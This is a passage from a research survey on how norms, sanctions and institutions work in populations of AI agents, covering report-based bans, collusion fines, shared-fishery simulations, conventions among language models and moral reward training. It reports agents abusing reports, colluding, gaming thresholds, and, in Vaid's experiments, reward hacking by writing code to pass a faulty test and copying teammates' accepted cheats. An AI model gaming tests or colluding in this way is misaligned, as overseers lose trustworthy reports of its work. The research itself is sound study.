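| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
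| Fishery, abuse hinted at | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire beat it in five, all with agents whose prompts encouraged them to abuse reports. Such agents file so many false reports that Backfire soon removes them. But with fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire did worse than random removal, because compliant agents also make mistakes. EscRepVote never removes an agent for a false report, so a designer who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect has good reason to prefer it.

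Small differences in the table mean little. Ye and Steinhardt reran EscRepVote in nine of the settings, with four runs each instead of eight. Its score changed from 2.76 to 3.40 with fine-tuned marketing agents, and from 3.93 to 3.13 with chatbots told to win. The gap between 3.25 and 3.38 in the second row is much smaller than either of these changes.

The scores show which agents a rule removed, but not whether the remaining agents behaved better. Agents learned from their prompts only that a report might get its target banned. They could see who had been removed, but not their own reliability scores or the outcome of their reports. A falling score was what Nardin and colleagues call an unnoticeable sanction. It filtered out unreliable reporters but gave them no reason to become honest.

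Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their environments are simplified and divide agents too neatly into good and bad. They didn't test attacks aimed at the checking model itself, and their proofs don't cover reporters that adapt or coordinate. They varied only how an institution weighs reports. They suggest trying compulsory reviews of randomly chosen agents, and milder penalties such as temporary suspension, which would reduce the harm from a wrong verdict.

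### Warnings, fines and a way back

In a market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, graduated penalties curbed collusion where a ban had failed. A program without a language model calculated from public sales data whether the two firms were dividing the products between them, so the experiment didn't rely on reports.

A firm that showed signs of collusion first got a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension, for example for five rounds. The fines were 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Warnings and suspensions expired after a time. A firm could also earn credits by competing properly for two rounds and use them to reduce a fine.

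Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for penalties to deter collusion:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

Here *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit from $1,000 to $1,300 a round. A 35% fine takes $455, which deters the firm only if the chance of a fine is at least 66%. A 75% fine takes $975, so a 31% chance is enough. Escalating fines let an institution start with a mild penalty and still deter firms that keep colluding.

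Over 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused 244 further requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough. So many fines suggest that the firms often kept colluding until it cost them money. Strong or severe collusion remained in 24.4% of runs.

The program based its penalties on market concentration and specialisation, and the researchers measured collusion by the same two quantities, so firms that learned to stay below the thresholds while limiting competition in some other way would have counted as a success. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. A better test would also measure whether buyers got lower prices.

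### Fishing without an enforcer

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that manage shared fisheries, pastures and water supplies themselves. Those that lasted tended to monitor use, start with light penalties and raise them for repeated breaches, settle disputes at little expense, and let members help to change the rules. The market program follows some of this pattern, but the firms had no part in making its rules. Each rule states whom it covers, what it requires, under what condition, and what happens otherwise, a format derived from work by Crawford and Ostrom.

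*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents had to work out their own arrangements for sharing a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, saw what everyone had taken, and talked. The remaining fish then doubled, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons were left, the stock collapsed.

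Each agent could safely take 10 tons of fish a month. If one took 20 while the others took 10, 40 tons remained and grew to 80. The next month's safe catch then fell to 8 tons each. The agents could object to overfishing, but the simulation had no formal reports or fines.

Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested in 2024 exhausted the shared resource early. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios. The figure dropped to 33.3% when a newcomer interested only in its own profit joined an established group of four. In some runs, the group persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches. Communication reduced overuse by 21%, which suggests that discussion partly took the place of enforcement.

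Another remedy was a one-sentence warning that the stock would shrink if every agent took more than the safe amount. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* that this helped smaller models, while large ones could sustain the fishery with or without it. They also mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and found that strong models could lead weaker ones to behave similarly. Much of the early failure therefore came from poor foresight, which penalties alone wouldn't correct. Institutions are better suited to problems like the greedy newcomer.

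### Separated powers for agent economies

Some designs for whole agent economies go much further than these experiments. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects that in existing systems the same agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. Ruan proposes to divide these powers among three branches:

- Legislation sets the task and its limits in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter.
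- Execution carries out the task in protected hardware, within those limits.
- Adjudication checks the output before release, and refers disputes to a "Judicial DAO", a court-like organisation that also operates through a blockchain.

Agents would have to deposit a stake and could lose part of it for misconduct. *Governance by Design* (2026) presents a related plan for agent societies across the internet, with formal membership that carries rights and duties, graduated sanctions, audit trails and procedures for amending the rules. Both plans draw on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who analysed societies by the functions their institutions perform.

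These plans address real weaknesses in the tested systems, but they are still proposals. Ruan illustrates the separation of powers with a design-level case study of cross-border financial settlement. The case study traces how the parts should work together, but it can't show whether agents would find ways around them. Independent tests would be especially useful because Ruan works for the foundation behind the proposed network, which has its own digital token.

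### Who makes the rules, checks the reports and hears appeals

In the reporting and market experiments, the researchers wrote the rules, much as a platform owner would. Noriega and colleagues point out that participants could also set the rules democratically, or elect somebody to make and enforce them. The content of the rules affects how easily agents can abuse reports. The chatbot norms in Ye and Steinhardt's study required agents to give useful and accurate answers as well as to avoid serious harm, so an agent could justifiably report a rival for a merely weak answer. A platform that wants fewer disputes could penalize only violations of specific prohibitions.

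Even capable models disagree about what counts as a breach. Ye and Steinhardt compared the model that labelled violators with a more expensive one, and the two agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the environment. The model that checked reports during the runs was much smaller. It saw the reporter's stated reason but no explanation from the accused, so a persuasive accuser could have an advantage.

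Accused agents in that study could not appeal, and an agent wrongly removed in round 2 lost everything it could have earned afterwards. The market program gave firms a way to recover from a penalty but not to contest it, though it kept a permanent log of evidence and decisions that an appeal body could examine.

Nardin and colleagues describe an earlier design in which two agents that disagree about a contract submit their evidence to an arbitrator. The arbitrator proposes a way to resume the contract or, if there is none, ends it and leaves the parties to go to court. Ruan's judicial organisation would have a similar task, though Ruan concedes it is unclear when participants would accept its rulings as legitimate.

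A court also needs somebody to hold responsible. Noriega and colleagues argue that an agent usually represents a person or organisation, which must bear the consequences of the agent's conduct. They therefore require a regulated system to manage its members' identities. Under EscRepVote, an owner whose reporter's score had dropped to 0.17 could replace it with a new agent that starts at 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt's populations admitted no newcomers, so agents could not be replaced in this way.

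## How norms, good and bad, spread through a population of agents

Agents can arrive at a shared practice without an institution to write it down, because each one adjusts to the partners it meets. Both useful and harmful practices can spread this way.

### Agreeing on a name

Suppose four agents exchange data and need a name for one column, which could be "client" or "customer". Neither name is better, but using different names causes errors. The naming game is a standard model of how such agents come to agree. Each agent keeps a list of names, which is empty at first. In each round, one agent speaks to another:

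- The speaker picks a name at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
- If the listener already has that name, both agents delete all their other names.
- If the listener doesn't have it, the listener adds it to its list.

The table shows each agent's list after each round of one possible game:

| Round | Who speaks to whom | Name | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
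| 1 | A to B | client | client | client | empty | empty |
| 2 | C to D | customer | client | client | customer | customer |
| 3 | A to C | client | client | client | customer, client | customer |
| 4 | B to C | client | client | client | client | customer |
| 5 | C to D | client | client | client | client | customer, client |
| 6 | A to D | client | client | client | client | client |

If D had spoken to C in round 4, C would have deleted "client" and the group would have been evenly split again. Chance meetings therefore decide which name wins. After round 6 no agent has another name to use, so the agreement lasts. No agent knew how many others used "client" or was trying to make the whole group agree.

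### Language models that settle on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language-model agents would also form shared conventions. In each interaction, two of 24 agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its last five interactions and was not told that it belonged to a population.

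Populations running on each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama) settled on a single letter. A larger population of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did agents choosing from the whole alphabet.

The agents didn't settle on each letter equally often, however. In a version with only Q and M, no model showed a statistically detectable preference on its first move. Yet M became the convention in all 40 runs with both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, in 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and in 26 of 40 with Claude. (The Claude result could be chance, since 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.) Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it appears only when agents interact.

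The bias comes from how agents respond to their histories. After a match, a Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter. After a mismatch, it almost always switched to its partner's letter. When both partners switch, they swap letters and the totals stay the same. The shift toward M came instead from agents that had failed to match twice. Those that had played Q and then M chose M next 55% of the time, while those that had played M and then Q chose M 85% of the time. If agents had no preference between the letters, the second figure would have been 45%, because the two histories are mirror images. By an agent's third interaction, the overall share of M had risen from 51% to 56%. Every extra M then appears in another agent's memory and makes M more likely again.

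In a follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had agents choose between pairs of words. Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes created one where they had none, and sometimes reversed one. In one reversal, a single Llama agent slightly preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

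Group size also affected how predictable the result was. To study large groups, Flint and colleagues extracted each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and simulated agents that chose according to those probabilities. In small groups, chance early meetings could lead the group to settle on either word. Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A pilot test with a few dozen agents may therefore be a poor guide to what thousands of copies will do.

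### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how well an established convention holds up. They started with a population in which every agent remembered only one letter, and added agents that always played the other. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest:

| Model | Population size | To overturn M, the favoured letter | To overturn Q |
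|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without outside pressure. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%, and theoretical models put it between 10% and 40%. For three of the language models, the thresholds are the smallest groups that succeeded within 30 rounds of the whole population, so smaller groups might succeed given more time. The agents also met at random, and according to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), the critical number depends on how encounters are structured. These thresholds may therefore not apply to agents that mostly deal with the same few partners.

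Agents may also follow a majority when nobody rewards them for agreeing. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed agents the current opinions of all the others and asked them to choose between two positions, *a* and *b*. They found that one formula fitted most of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The probability that an agent chooses *a* is

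*P* = ½[1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))]

Here *m* is the share of agents holding *a* minus the share holding *b*, *β* is the strength of conformity, and *h* is the model's own bias towards *a*. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1.

Suppose *β* is 2 and 90% of the agents hold *b*, so *m* is −0.8. With a weak leaning toward *a* of *h* = 0.1, an agent chooses *a* 60% of the time when opinion is evenly split, but only 6% of the time against this majority. That is below the 10% who hold *a*, so the majority for *b* grows. With *h* = 0.4, an agent chooses *a* 17% of the time against the same majority, so the majority shrinks. A group can therefore keep a position that its members would reject if they started from an even split.

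In one run, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a population of 50. The population switched sides and stayed there after the 35 had left, although its members had no memory of earlier rounds. On another topic, renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of hostile agents could tip a population, but 35 is a large number relative to 50. They also call a group "misaligned" whenever it ends up on the side opposite its own leaning, whether or not that side is worse.

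### Why a norm is harder to sustain than a convention

If everyone plays M, an agent that switches to Q gets −50 instead of 100 at its next meeting, even if no one notices or punishes the switch. A norm of giving lacks this protection, because an agent in the donation game scores higher by withholding, even when everyone else gives.

Sanctions can make up for that. Anagnou and Salge take from Bicchieri the point that norms can turn a social dilemma into a coordination game, in which the best choice depends on what others do. Suppose the cost is 1 and the benefit 3, and an agent that follows the norm gives and also imposes a loss of 2 on any partner that withholds. Leaving aside what punishing costs the punisher, A's payoffs are:

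| | B follows the norm | B ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the norm** | 2 | −1 |
| **A ignores it** | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0 |

A now does best by matching what B does. If a share *x* of A's possible partners follow the norm, A's expected payoff is 3*x* − 1 if it follows the norm and *x* if it ignores it, so following is better when *x* is more than one half. The norm can then spread or collapse much as a convention does. But the norm still depends on agents willing to punish, and the same kind of punishment can uphold a harmful rule.

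A norm is harder to sustain when agents gain more by breaking it. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) analyses the game of chicken, in which each of two agents wants the other to give way but both do badly if neither does. Under a norm such as stopping at a red light, the agents can use a signal to settle who yields. As the reward for not yielding grows, obeying the signal is an agent's best response under a narrower range of conditions.

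An agent in this position has reason to watch whether others are punished for breaking the norm. If it sees a breach go unpunished, it may conclude that *x* is low and that following the norm is no longer in its interest.

### Copying an accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how language-model agents respond when a teammate breaks a rule. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. Across 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests. Agents could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong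 answer the test expected.

When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams of 4 or 16, with a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the opening round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the file was empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Cheating was still banned, but the sentence indicated what the system would reward. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team members cheated without it.

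A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But an earlier model from the same developer, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) that Vaid cites. About 80% of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so the most detailed results describe that model.

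### What rejecting the cheat changed

If agents copy cheats because the system accepts them, rejection should stop the copying. Vaid tested this by showing agents identical code with different labels. Agents copied a cheat much less often when it was labeled "rejected", but most still copied it.

In one version, agents read a line under the accepted cheat saying that an audit had reversed the decision and that the cheat's author had been penalised. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Most agents still cheated, but the penalty was only a line of text, and nothing in the task showed that they would lose anything themselves.

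Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the file went on to cheat, about five times the rate among agents working alone.

When a cheat is labelled as rejected, it loses its approval, but other agents can still see how it works. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was the only example of code that passed. Showing lone agents a snippet of cheating code, with no author or label, raised the number who cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Approval clearly matters too, since changing only the label changed how many agents copied the same code. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the shared file helps. Deletion would remove the example, but it would also prevent honest agents from seeing what to watch for.

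Warnings from honest teammates worked well if they came early. When the cheat in the file had no label, a team chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. Copying hardly changed when an honest agent instead left a note in the file, above its own code, explaining why it had stopped. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before then.

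The effect also carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a different problem with an empty file, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Most of the carry-over therefore depended on agents still having the earlier conversation in context.

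### From neighbour to neighbour

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from a single agent in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent's first cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds.

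Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison alone doesn't prove that agents picked up the habit from their neighbours, because Vaid did not assign cheating neighbours at random after the first round, and agents in the same part of a network may cheat for a shared reason. The experiments with labelled files are stronger evidence of cause, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

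The spread of cheating also depended heavily on the task. On a second programming problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. A cheat that spreads through one population may therefore fail to spread in another with the same model and rules.

Agents have also coordinated on harmful conduct outside experiments designed to study it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents did so during an evaluation.

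### Rebukes on MoltBook

In Vaid's experiments, honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up. Researchers could use MoltBook, the social network for AI agents, to see whether agents speak up against cheating when no experimenter has planted them.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt action, because these contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to". Comments on these posts were more likely than comments on others to warn, for example, that something was unsafe or against the rules. Manik and Wang interpret this as selective social regulation.

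The evidence for that is thin. A post saying "you should read this poem" would count as prompting action, and a comment saying "this isn't risky" could count as a warning. Most comments were classified as neither approval nor warning, and approval was more common than warnings overall. Manik and Wang also did not know whether any agent carried out the instructions or refrained because of a warning.

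*MoltNet* examines a clearer case of intrusion, in which posts for a token-trading protocol called mbc-20 flooded the site in February 2026 and made up 96% of everything posted on one day. The posts appeared in 47 of 160 communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Agents discussed the protocol in ordinary language in 30 of these 47, and at least one agent complained in 21 of the 30. Agents also discussed it in 60 communities the posts had not reached, and 30 of those had complaints too.

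Some communities complained without having suffered an intrusion themselves, which looks like third-party enforcement. But a community counted as complaining even if it produced only one complaint. Of the 886 posts that discussed the protocol, 305 were complaints, and 88 of those only hinted at dissatisfaction. The study doesn't establish whether the agents behind the flood posted less after others had complained.

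The agents probably did not even read the complaints. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and found that 91.4% of posters never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Downvoting was about the easiest sanction available to agents, but only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received any downvotes.

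### Whether agents changed, and who steered them

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether social feedback changed what agents wrote. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out those with the best and worst votes, and measured whether the agent's next ten posts were closer in meaning to the successful ones. Shuffling the votes at random gave almost the same results, so the votes had no visible effect on content. Agents' later writing also didn't move closer to the posts they had commented on.

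*MoltNet* reports the opposite about rewards: agents posted more after their most popular post, especially if they were well liked. Both findings could be true, since *MoltNet*'s is about how much agents post and the other is about what they post about. But the *MoltNet* result may have a simpler explanation. If votes were easier to get when the site was new, an agent's most popular post would tend to come early, and most of its other posts would follow it even if the votes had no influence. The study by Li, Li and Zhou is more convincing on this point because it includes a comparison with shuffled votes.

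Neither study followed agents that had received a rebuke. An agent could stop posting a dangerous command after a warning but still write about the same subjects, so a measure of overall meaning might miss the change. A better test would compare agents that received a warning with similar agents that posted the same thing without one, and count how often each group posted it again.

People also shaped much of what happened on the site. A person has to install the software that runs an agent and verify the agent's account. By default, the agent then fetches a file of instructions from MoltBook every 30 minutes and carries them out step by step. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old versions of the site's instruction files and found six changes made during their study. New posting limits changed agents' behaviour immediately. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until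 the operators made it an explicit step in the file. After a redesign at the start of March, daily posts halved.

A shared habit on MoltBook may come from a shared instruction rather than a norm. Anagnou and Salge compare this to animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source, which doesn't make drinking there a norm. To tell the two explanations apart, they propose removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another and seeing whether the pattern disappears. Researchers could run this test on a replay of a site's logs. If agents kept writing the same kinds of posts with all votes and replies cut off, their instructions or training would be the more likely cause.

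## How a single agent learns and comes to hold a norm

Suppose A joins a society whose members must return a service when asked, but nobody tells A the rule. A sees C return a service to D, and later sees other agents fine E for refusing to return one. With experience, A may come to return services without working out whether refusing would benefit it. This change is internalisation, the process by which an agent comes to follow a norm without regard to sanctions.

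### From noticing a rule to following it automatically

The EMIL architectures model these steps explicitly. EMIL-A agents recognise norms, estimate how much they matter and decide whether to comply. A later version, EMIL-I-A, adds internalisation:

1. **Recognition.** From what others do and demand, A forms three beliefs: that a norm exists, that it applies to A, and that others penalise breaches or reward compliance.
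2. **Salience.** A estimates how prominent the norm is in its group, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. **Decision.** A weighs costs and benefits. It complies if the chance of a penalty seems higher than the risk it is willing to take.
4. **Internalisation.** Once salience reaches 1 and A has made the same decision ten times in a row, it stops calculating and simply complies.

The last step is reversible. Agent A starts calculating again if the norm's salience falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation has become more salient.

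A keeps its estimate of salience up to date from several cues, each with its own weight:

| Cue | Weight |
|---|---|
| A itself complies with the norm, or breaks it | +0.99 or −0.99 |
| Somebody states the norm | +0.99 |
| Somebody penalises a breach and explains that it broke a norm | +0.99 |
| Somebody penalises a breach without explanation | +0.33 |
| Neighbours comply | +0.33 |
| Neighbours break the norm and go unpunished | −0.66 |

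In the simulations by Villatoro and colleagues, a penalty that comes with an explanation counts three times as much as one without. *Punish and Voice* compares simulated agents that track salience with people playing the same public goods game, and reports that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a message about the norm.

### A market for shared services

In the simulated market used to test EMIL-I-A, 50 agents share services such as storage and computing time. Sharing keeps a provider busy for a while, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff asks for services and never provides any. Quality drops when a provider takes on too many clients. Two norms compete in this market, "always share" and "share only if the quality stays high".

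The main test ran for 20,000 steps under changing conditions. At step 2,000, providers' capacity fell from unlimited to three clients. From step 5,000, agents were content with low quality, and from step 15,000 they wanted high quality again. The agents first internalised "always share", then switched to the quality norm, then back to "always share", and finally to the quality norm again.

The designers then replaced some of these agents with others that learned only from their own payoffs. Successful exchanges rose in proportion to the number of internalisers. This doesn't show that internalisation caused the increase, because the two kinds of agent differed in other ways. The internalisers knew both norms from the start and ignored the cost of punishing when deciding whether to punish. The payoff learners never punished. A fairer comparison would use EMIL agents with only the internalisation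 step removed.

When no agent knew the norms at the outset, the population never recognised them, but five informed agents out of 50 were enough.

### What happens when sanctions stop

If every agent has internalised a norm, nobody breaks it and it needs no enforcement. The harder case is a population where some agents start to break the norm and nobody responds. None of the five experiments with EMIL-I-A switched off sanctions, but the weights suggest what would happen.

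Suppose A keeps sharing while all its neighbours refuse and go unpunished. A's own compliance contributes 0.99 and the neighbours' breaches −0.66. If the cues simply add up, the total is +0.33, so the norm stays salient for A. A would keep sharing with free-riders indefinitely, although the designers meant agents to drop norms that others ignore. In any step where A breaks the norm, the total is −1.65.

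Exceptions can weaken a norm in the same way. The agents could break a norm in an emergency, as a driver might stop at a green light for an ambulance. But their neighbours counted every exception as an unpunished breach, and frequent emergencies eventually made agents go back to calculating whether to comply.

### Learning what the group disapproves of

An EMIL agent has built-in concepts of norms and breaches. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents that start without these concepts. The agents see their surroundings only as coloured pixels, but they also have access to a public record of who punished whom and what the punisher saw just before.

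Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would punish the conduct in a given image. The agent also gets an extra reward for punishing as the group does:

- +*α* if it punishes conduct that the classifier rates at least 50% likely to draw punishment
- −*β* if it punishes any other conduct
- 0 if it doesn't punish

In the main experiments, *β* was twice *α*. The extra reward offsets what an agent loses by punishing, so agents have a reason to punish rather than leave it to others.

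In one of the two test games, 16 agents harvest red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each has an incentive to leave planting to the others. Agents take on the colour of the berry they last planted and may turn grey when they eat, which makes free-riders easy to spot. Agents can also zap one another with a beam. The first hit freezes the target, and a second soon afterwards takes 10 points from it.

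Over 20 runs, agents with classifiers were more likely than ordinary reward-trained agents to settle on one colour, and they earned more even after losses from punishment. They did not zap more often in total, so the improvement must have come from how they used the beam. In the second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, agents with classifiers again did better than ordinary ones.

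The classifier learns whatever the group happens to punish. In some runs, the agents planted blue early by chance, the classifiers learned to classify it as approved, and the group settled on blue even though no agent preferred it.

Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning, earnings in the pollution game rose sharply and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop breaking the norm, the classifier sees no more examples of breaches and may forget that the group disapproves of them. Agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed did better than ordinary agents, but not as well as those with the full public record.

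These agents have a built-in motive to enforce norms but none to comply with them. They comply only because breaches get them zapped.

### Practising on a pointless rule

Enforcement is also a skill, because an agent has to notice an offender, chase it and aim. In 2022, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* that a pointless rule can help agents learn this skill.

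Eight agents at a time gather berries worth 4 points each. One type is poisonous, but its effect begins only 100 steps later, when every further berry becomes worth just 1 point. By then an agent has eaten many others, so it can hardly tell which one did the harm. (An earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, had 24 types of berry.)

A taboo can supply the missing information. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the others see it change colour. An agent that zaps another loses 20 points and its target loses 35, but if the target has changed colour, the zapper also receives 35, for a net gain of 15. Köster and colleagues trained 15 populations with a taboo on the poisonous berry and 15 with an additional taboo on a harmless berry. They compared both groups with populations that had no taboos.

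Agents learned to avoid the poison under either set of rules, but never without taboos. The group also earned more in total under either set, despite the losses from punishment.

When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, the populations with the pointless rule earned significantly more than the others in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pointless rule produced more offenders early on, which gave agents more practice at punishing them. Agents that learn to chase offenders under one rule can use that skill under another, but they have to learn to avoid each type of forbidden berry separately. As punishment became more reliable, agents also learned more quickly to avoid the poisonous berry.

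Two features of the experiment limit what builders of agent societies can learn from it. The game rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so no agent had to bear a loss to enforce the rule. The researchers also chose the taboos, and agents that invented their own might come up with only pointless ones.

Köster and colleagues then placed each trained agent alone in a room with a single berry. The agents avoided forbidden berries, including the harmless one, even though no other agent was there to punish them. This looks like internalisation, but the agents could not learn during the test, so they may have been repeating a habit that would have faded once they found that eating the berry no longer led to a penalty.

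### Moral motives written into the reward

A designer can also reward compliance directly. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the payoffs from the game with rewards based on moral theories. Three of them are:

- Rule-based: −*ξ* if the agent withholds from a partner that gave in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. Tennant and colleagues set *ξ* to 5.
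- Outcome-based: the sum of both agents' payoffs.
- Fairness-based: 1 − |*x* − *y*|/(*x* + *y*), where *x* and *y* are the two payoffs. The reward is 1 when they are equal.

The table shows these rewards for A in the donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. The fairness formula divides by the sum of the payoffs, which is 0 when both agents withhold, so the fairness column adds 2 to each payoff before applying the formula.

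| This round | A's payoff | Outcome-based | Fairness-based | Rule-based, if B gave last time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Only A gives | −1 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Only B gives | 3 | 2 | 1/3 | −5 |
| Both withhold | 0 | 0 | 1 | −5 |

An outcome-based agent faces no dilemma, because giving raises its reward by 2 whatever B does. A fairness-based agent does best by matching B, but it values mutual withholding as highly as mutual giving. A rule-based agent returns every service. If B withheld last time, the agent's reward is 0 whether or not it serves B, so the rule does not determine its choice.

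These differences matter when the partner is selfish. In any one round, an outcome-based agent gives even to a partner that always withholds, losing 1 while the partner gains 3. Tennant and colleagues note that in earlier studies, agents trained to care about others were exploited when they met other types of agent. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) summarises similar findings that ethical constraints can encourage cooperation in language models but may leave them more open to exploitation.

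*Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024) reports that in mixed populations, certain types of moral agent steered selfish agents towards more cooperation. These are probably types whose help depends on how their partner behaves, as in direct reciprocity.

### Fine-tuning a language model with moral rewards

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi applied such rewards to a small language model, Gemma2-2b. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either tit for tat or another copy of itself that was also learning. The prompt called the moves "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model could not recall a textbook answer.

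Training changed the model's play as intended. When Tennant and colleagues rewarded it for its own points, it learned to defect. With the rule-based reward, it almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated. With the outcome-based reward, it learned to cooperate, even though it was prompted to get the highest possible score. A model trained to be selfish for 500 rounds became more cooperative after 500 more with a moral reward.

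Tennant and colleagues then tested the models on four other games, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4". The rule-trained model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The outcome-trained model cooperated in every game, including one where defecting would have produced a larger joint payoff, so it had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise that payoff.

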